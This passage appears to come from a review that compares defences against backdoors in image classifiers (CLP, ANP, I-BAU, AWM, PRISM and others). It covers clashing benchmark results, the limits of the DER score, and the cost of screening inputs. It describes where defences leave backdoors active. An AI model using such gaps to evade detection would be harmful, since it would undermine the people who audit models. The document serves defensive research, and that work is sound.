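### Results with two images per class

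As the clean set shrank, FT-SAM and neural attention distillation lost much more accuracy, while SAU was affected less. The pruning methods were steadier. ANP's accuracy loss hardly changed, but its median attack success rate rose.

Wu and Wang had found the opposite for ANP. In their tests with 50 images, accuracy fell by 6.5 points while the average ASR stayed near 2%. The results may differ because Wu and Wang's data-size experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whereas Dunnett and colleagues also included MobileNet, EfficientNet and datasets with up to 200 classes. Wu and Wang had to halve ANP's perturbation budget for an earlier version of MobileNet, an adjustment that a benchmark using default settings does not include. Chai and Chen's traffic-sign tests, with one image per class, had shown the same pattern as the benchmark.

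For a defender, a surviving backdoor is the worse failure, because an accuracy check won't reveal it.

The benchmark also weakens the case for AWM, which uses soft weight masks. Chai and Chen reported that AWM beat ANP at every clean-set size from ten to 5,000 images. Dunnett and colleagues ran AWM with the original code and published settings, and found that ANP consistently did better. AWM preserved accuracy well but left a high ASR.

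They suggest that AWM's penalty may be the cause, because it adds up all the masks without dividing by their number. A penalty setting chosen for one network can therefore be too strong or too weak for a network of another size. Chai and Chen's results on ResNet-18 may well be correct, but a defender with ten images and a different architecture can't count on getting the same results.

### Why the benchmarks disagree with the original papers

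Zheng and colleagues reported that CLP left an average ASR of 3% on CIFAR-10 when a tenth of the training data was poisoned. In BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 tests, the ASR after CLP mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues think that heavier poisoning involves more neurons, so CLP can't prune enough of them without harming accuracy. Their explanation is consistent with CLP's outlier test, which can miss backdoor channels when there are too many.

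The architecture may matter too. BackdoorBench used PreAct-ResNet18, which normalises features before each convolution, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested on ResNet-18, which normalises them afterwards. CLP merges each convolution with the normalisation that follows it, and these layers don't pair up as directly in a PreAct network.

The other methods responded differently to the poisoning rate:

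- ANP and I-BAU did relatively well at all five rates, apart from a few attacks.
- After fine-tuning, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply.
- ANP pruned 328 neurons from a network with a SIG backdoor at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. Triggered images still clustered together in the first repaired network's features, but not in the second's.

Wu and colleagues conclude that heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to find. Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on most methods, although FT-SAM did markedly worse at low rates. They tested no rates below 1%, and their averages over several architectures could hide opposite trends.

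The two benchmarks also disagree about BadNets. Wu and colleagues found that most defences remove it easily, while Dunnett and colleagues found that most methods gave widely varying results against it. Wu and colleagues' finding comes from one architecture and a large clean set, so it is a poor guide for someone with only 20 clean images. Both groups found Blended hard to defend against, although it dates from 2017.

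Settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. In BackdoorBench, the thresholds of CLP and ANP strongly affected both accuracy and ASR, whereas I-BAU's setting made little difference. BackdoorBench's CLP module, *defense.clp*, lets the user try a range of values for the threshold u and measures accuracy and ASR for each, using triggered test images. This is useful for research, but a defender has no triggered images and so can't measure ASR this way.

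Some methods don't work on some architectures. BackdoorBench's implementation of ANP needs batch normalisation, which ConvNeXt and vision transformers don't have, and CLP doesn't work on attention layers. For those models, the choice is between fine-tuning methods and leaving the weights unchanged.

### One backdoored model, with and without clean data

To compare repairs, Wu and colleagues combine accuracy and ASR in a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

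DER = ½ · [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in ACC) + 1]

Here ASR and ACC are fractions, so a drop of ten percentage points counts as 0.1. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect repair of a backdoor that always works scores 1.

The study that introduced Grond, the attack that spreads its backdoor over many channels, directly compares the three repairs below on one CIFAR-10 network. Other researchers invented all three repairs. The network began with an ACC of 93.4% and an ASR of 98.0%, and the last column applies the formula to the study's results.

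| Repair | Clean images | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR left (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 0 | 0.1 | 87.9 | 0.55 |
| ANP | 500 | 2.0 | 94.0 | 0.51 |
| I-BAU | 500 | 3.0 | 93.9 | 0.51 |

Of the three repairs, CLP left the most accurate network and the weakest backdoor, and it used no data. ANP used 500 images and left a less accurate network with a slightly stronger backdoor. But all three repairs failed, so it would be better not to deploy this model.

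The DER can hide such failures. If a network has 93% accuracy and a backdoor that always works, a repair might make it give the same harmless answer to every image. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy would fall to 10% and its ASR to zero. Its DER would then be 0.585, higher than any score in the table, although the network is useless.

The ranking reverses on more conventional attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ANP succeeded in 10 of 16 cases and CLP in 2.

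Lin and colleagues' paper shares two authors with the CLP paper, so hostility to CLP is an unlikely explanation for the result, though the paper does present a successor to CLP. ANP also had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The result supports using clean data when there are thousands of images, but doesn't show that ANP would beat CLP with only 20 images.

BackdoorBench's public leaderboard lists results for each pair of attack and defence, and a defender can look up a specific architecture and dataset. It doesn't vary the size of the clean set, but Dunnett and colleagues did. Their results favour FT-SAM or SAU with 100 images per class. With two per class, FT-SAM becomes much less attractive, and SAU holds up better.

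### What 183 defence papers tested

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues helps explain why methods often do worse in other researchers' tests. It covers 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Many of the methods assume clean training data. Only about 20% of the papers include ImageNet-1K, about 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence, and roughly 5% report how long the defence takes.

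Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used five attacks and four architectures, including a vision transformer, and kept each method's default settings. They consider the defaults the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that using them probably understates what several methods can do.

The tests included I-BAU but not CLP or ANP. The table gives averages on CIFAR-100 over the attacks and architectures. SCALE-UP leaves the network unchanged and looks for suspicious inputs.

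| Poisoning rate | I-BAU: ACC / ASR (%) | Neural attention distillation | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no backdoor) | 39.6 / 0.6 | 68.3 / 0.6 | 62.4 / 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 39.4 / 24.6 | 65.1 / 32.0 | 62.2 / 48.6 |
| 1% | 40.2 / 24.6 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 63.2 / 62.4 |
| 5% | 38.6 / 25.9 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 61.2 / 78.0 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.2 | 62.1 / 25.0 | 55.5 / 84.3 |

Networks repaired with I-BAU were about 40% accurate whether or not they had contained a backdoor, so the loss comes from the repair and its settings. Neural attention distillation left accuracy more than 20 percentage points higher and removed about as much of the backdoor at the higher poisoning rates. In the I-BAU paper's tests, distillation was the method that severely reduced accuracy.

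When Min and colleagues re-tested I-BAU on CIFAR-100, it had the opposite problem. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the average ASR was 71%. The two groups used different code, networks and attacks, and I-BAU's results evidently depend so much on these details that another defender could not predict their own from either figure.

How well a defence removes a backdoor also depends on chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. A defender normally repairs a model once and sees only its clean accuracy.

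### Screening inputs instead of repairing the model

A defender can also leave the weights unchanged and check each image as it arrives. SCALE-UP does this without clean data by testing whether a prediction stays the same when the image's pixel values are scaled up. It did poorly on CIFAR-100, as the table shows, with the attack still succeeding on most triggered images at poisoning rates of 1% and above.

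*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang et al., January 2026) proposed PRISM, which checks the suspect model's predictions against a vision-language model. Such models, for example CLIP, can score how well an image matches a class name. Because the vision-language model was not involved in the suspect model's training, it should not react to the trigger.

PRISM processes each image as follows:

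1. The suspect model predicts a class ŷ.
2. The vision-language model scores every class. Its score S combines the image's similarity to the class name with its similarity to a prototype, the average of earlier images that PRISM accepted for that class.
3. PRISM measures how strongly the second model supports the first one's answer: Δ = exp(S_ŷ − highest score of any other class).
4. If Δ is above a threshold, PRISM keeps the suspect model's answer and updates its records. Otherwise it uses the vision-language model's answer.

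When the two models agree, Δ is at least 1. If the vision-language model strongly prefers another class, Δ is close to 0. A fixed threshold would work badly because some classes are harder to tell apart than others, so PRISM sets one for each class from the values it has seen:

τ = μ + σ · [ζ + (γ/6)(ζ² − 1)]

Here μ, σ and γ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of Δ for that class, and ζ controls how strict the test is. PRISM leaves out the skewness at first and phases it in over about 100 images. PRISM accepts images above the threshold, so raising it must cause more rejections. Yet Xu and colleagues say that positive skewness reduces false rejections by raising the threshold.

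PRISM needs no labelled examples or access to the weights, but it does need the class names, a stream of real queries to learn from, and a public vision-language model that the defender trusts to be free of backdoors. Xu and colleagues tested it on 17 datasets and against 11 attacks, and report an ASR below 1% on CIFAR-10 with a slight gain in clean accuracy. They also report that it withstood an attacker who floods the system with triggered images, which is a threat because PRISM learns from the queries it receives.

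CIFAR-10 is a favourable test, since planes, cats and trucks are common in the data used to train vision-language models. On a specialised task, such as classifying medical scans, the vision-language model may recognise the classes poorly. It would then reject correct answers and replace them with worse ones. The prototypes reduce this problem, but they start without images and improve only as PRISM accepts them. If the vision-language model is accurate on the task, the defender could use it alone and discard the suspect model.

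PRISM also has to run a second model on every query for as long as the system is in use, whereas CLP runs once and takes a few seconds. One of the models that Xu and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has about 600 times as many weights as a ResNet-18. They reduce the work by storing the parts of the calculation that don't change between images, and CLIP is much smaller, but either model still has to process every image. The backdoor also stays in the network, so anyone who copies the network and runs it without PRISM is exposed to the original attack.
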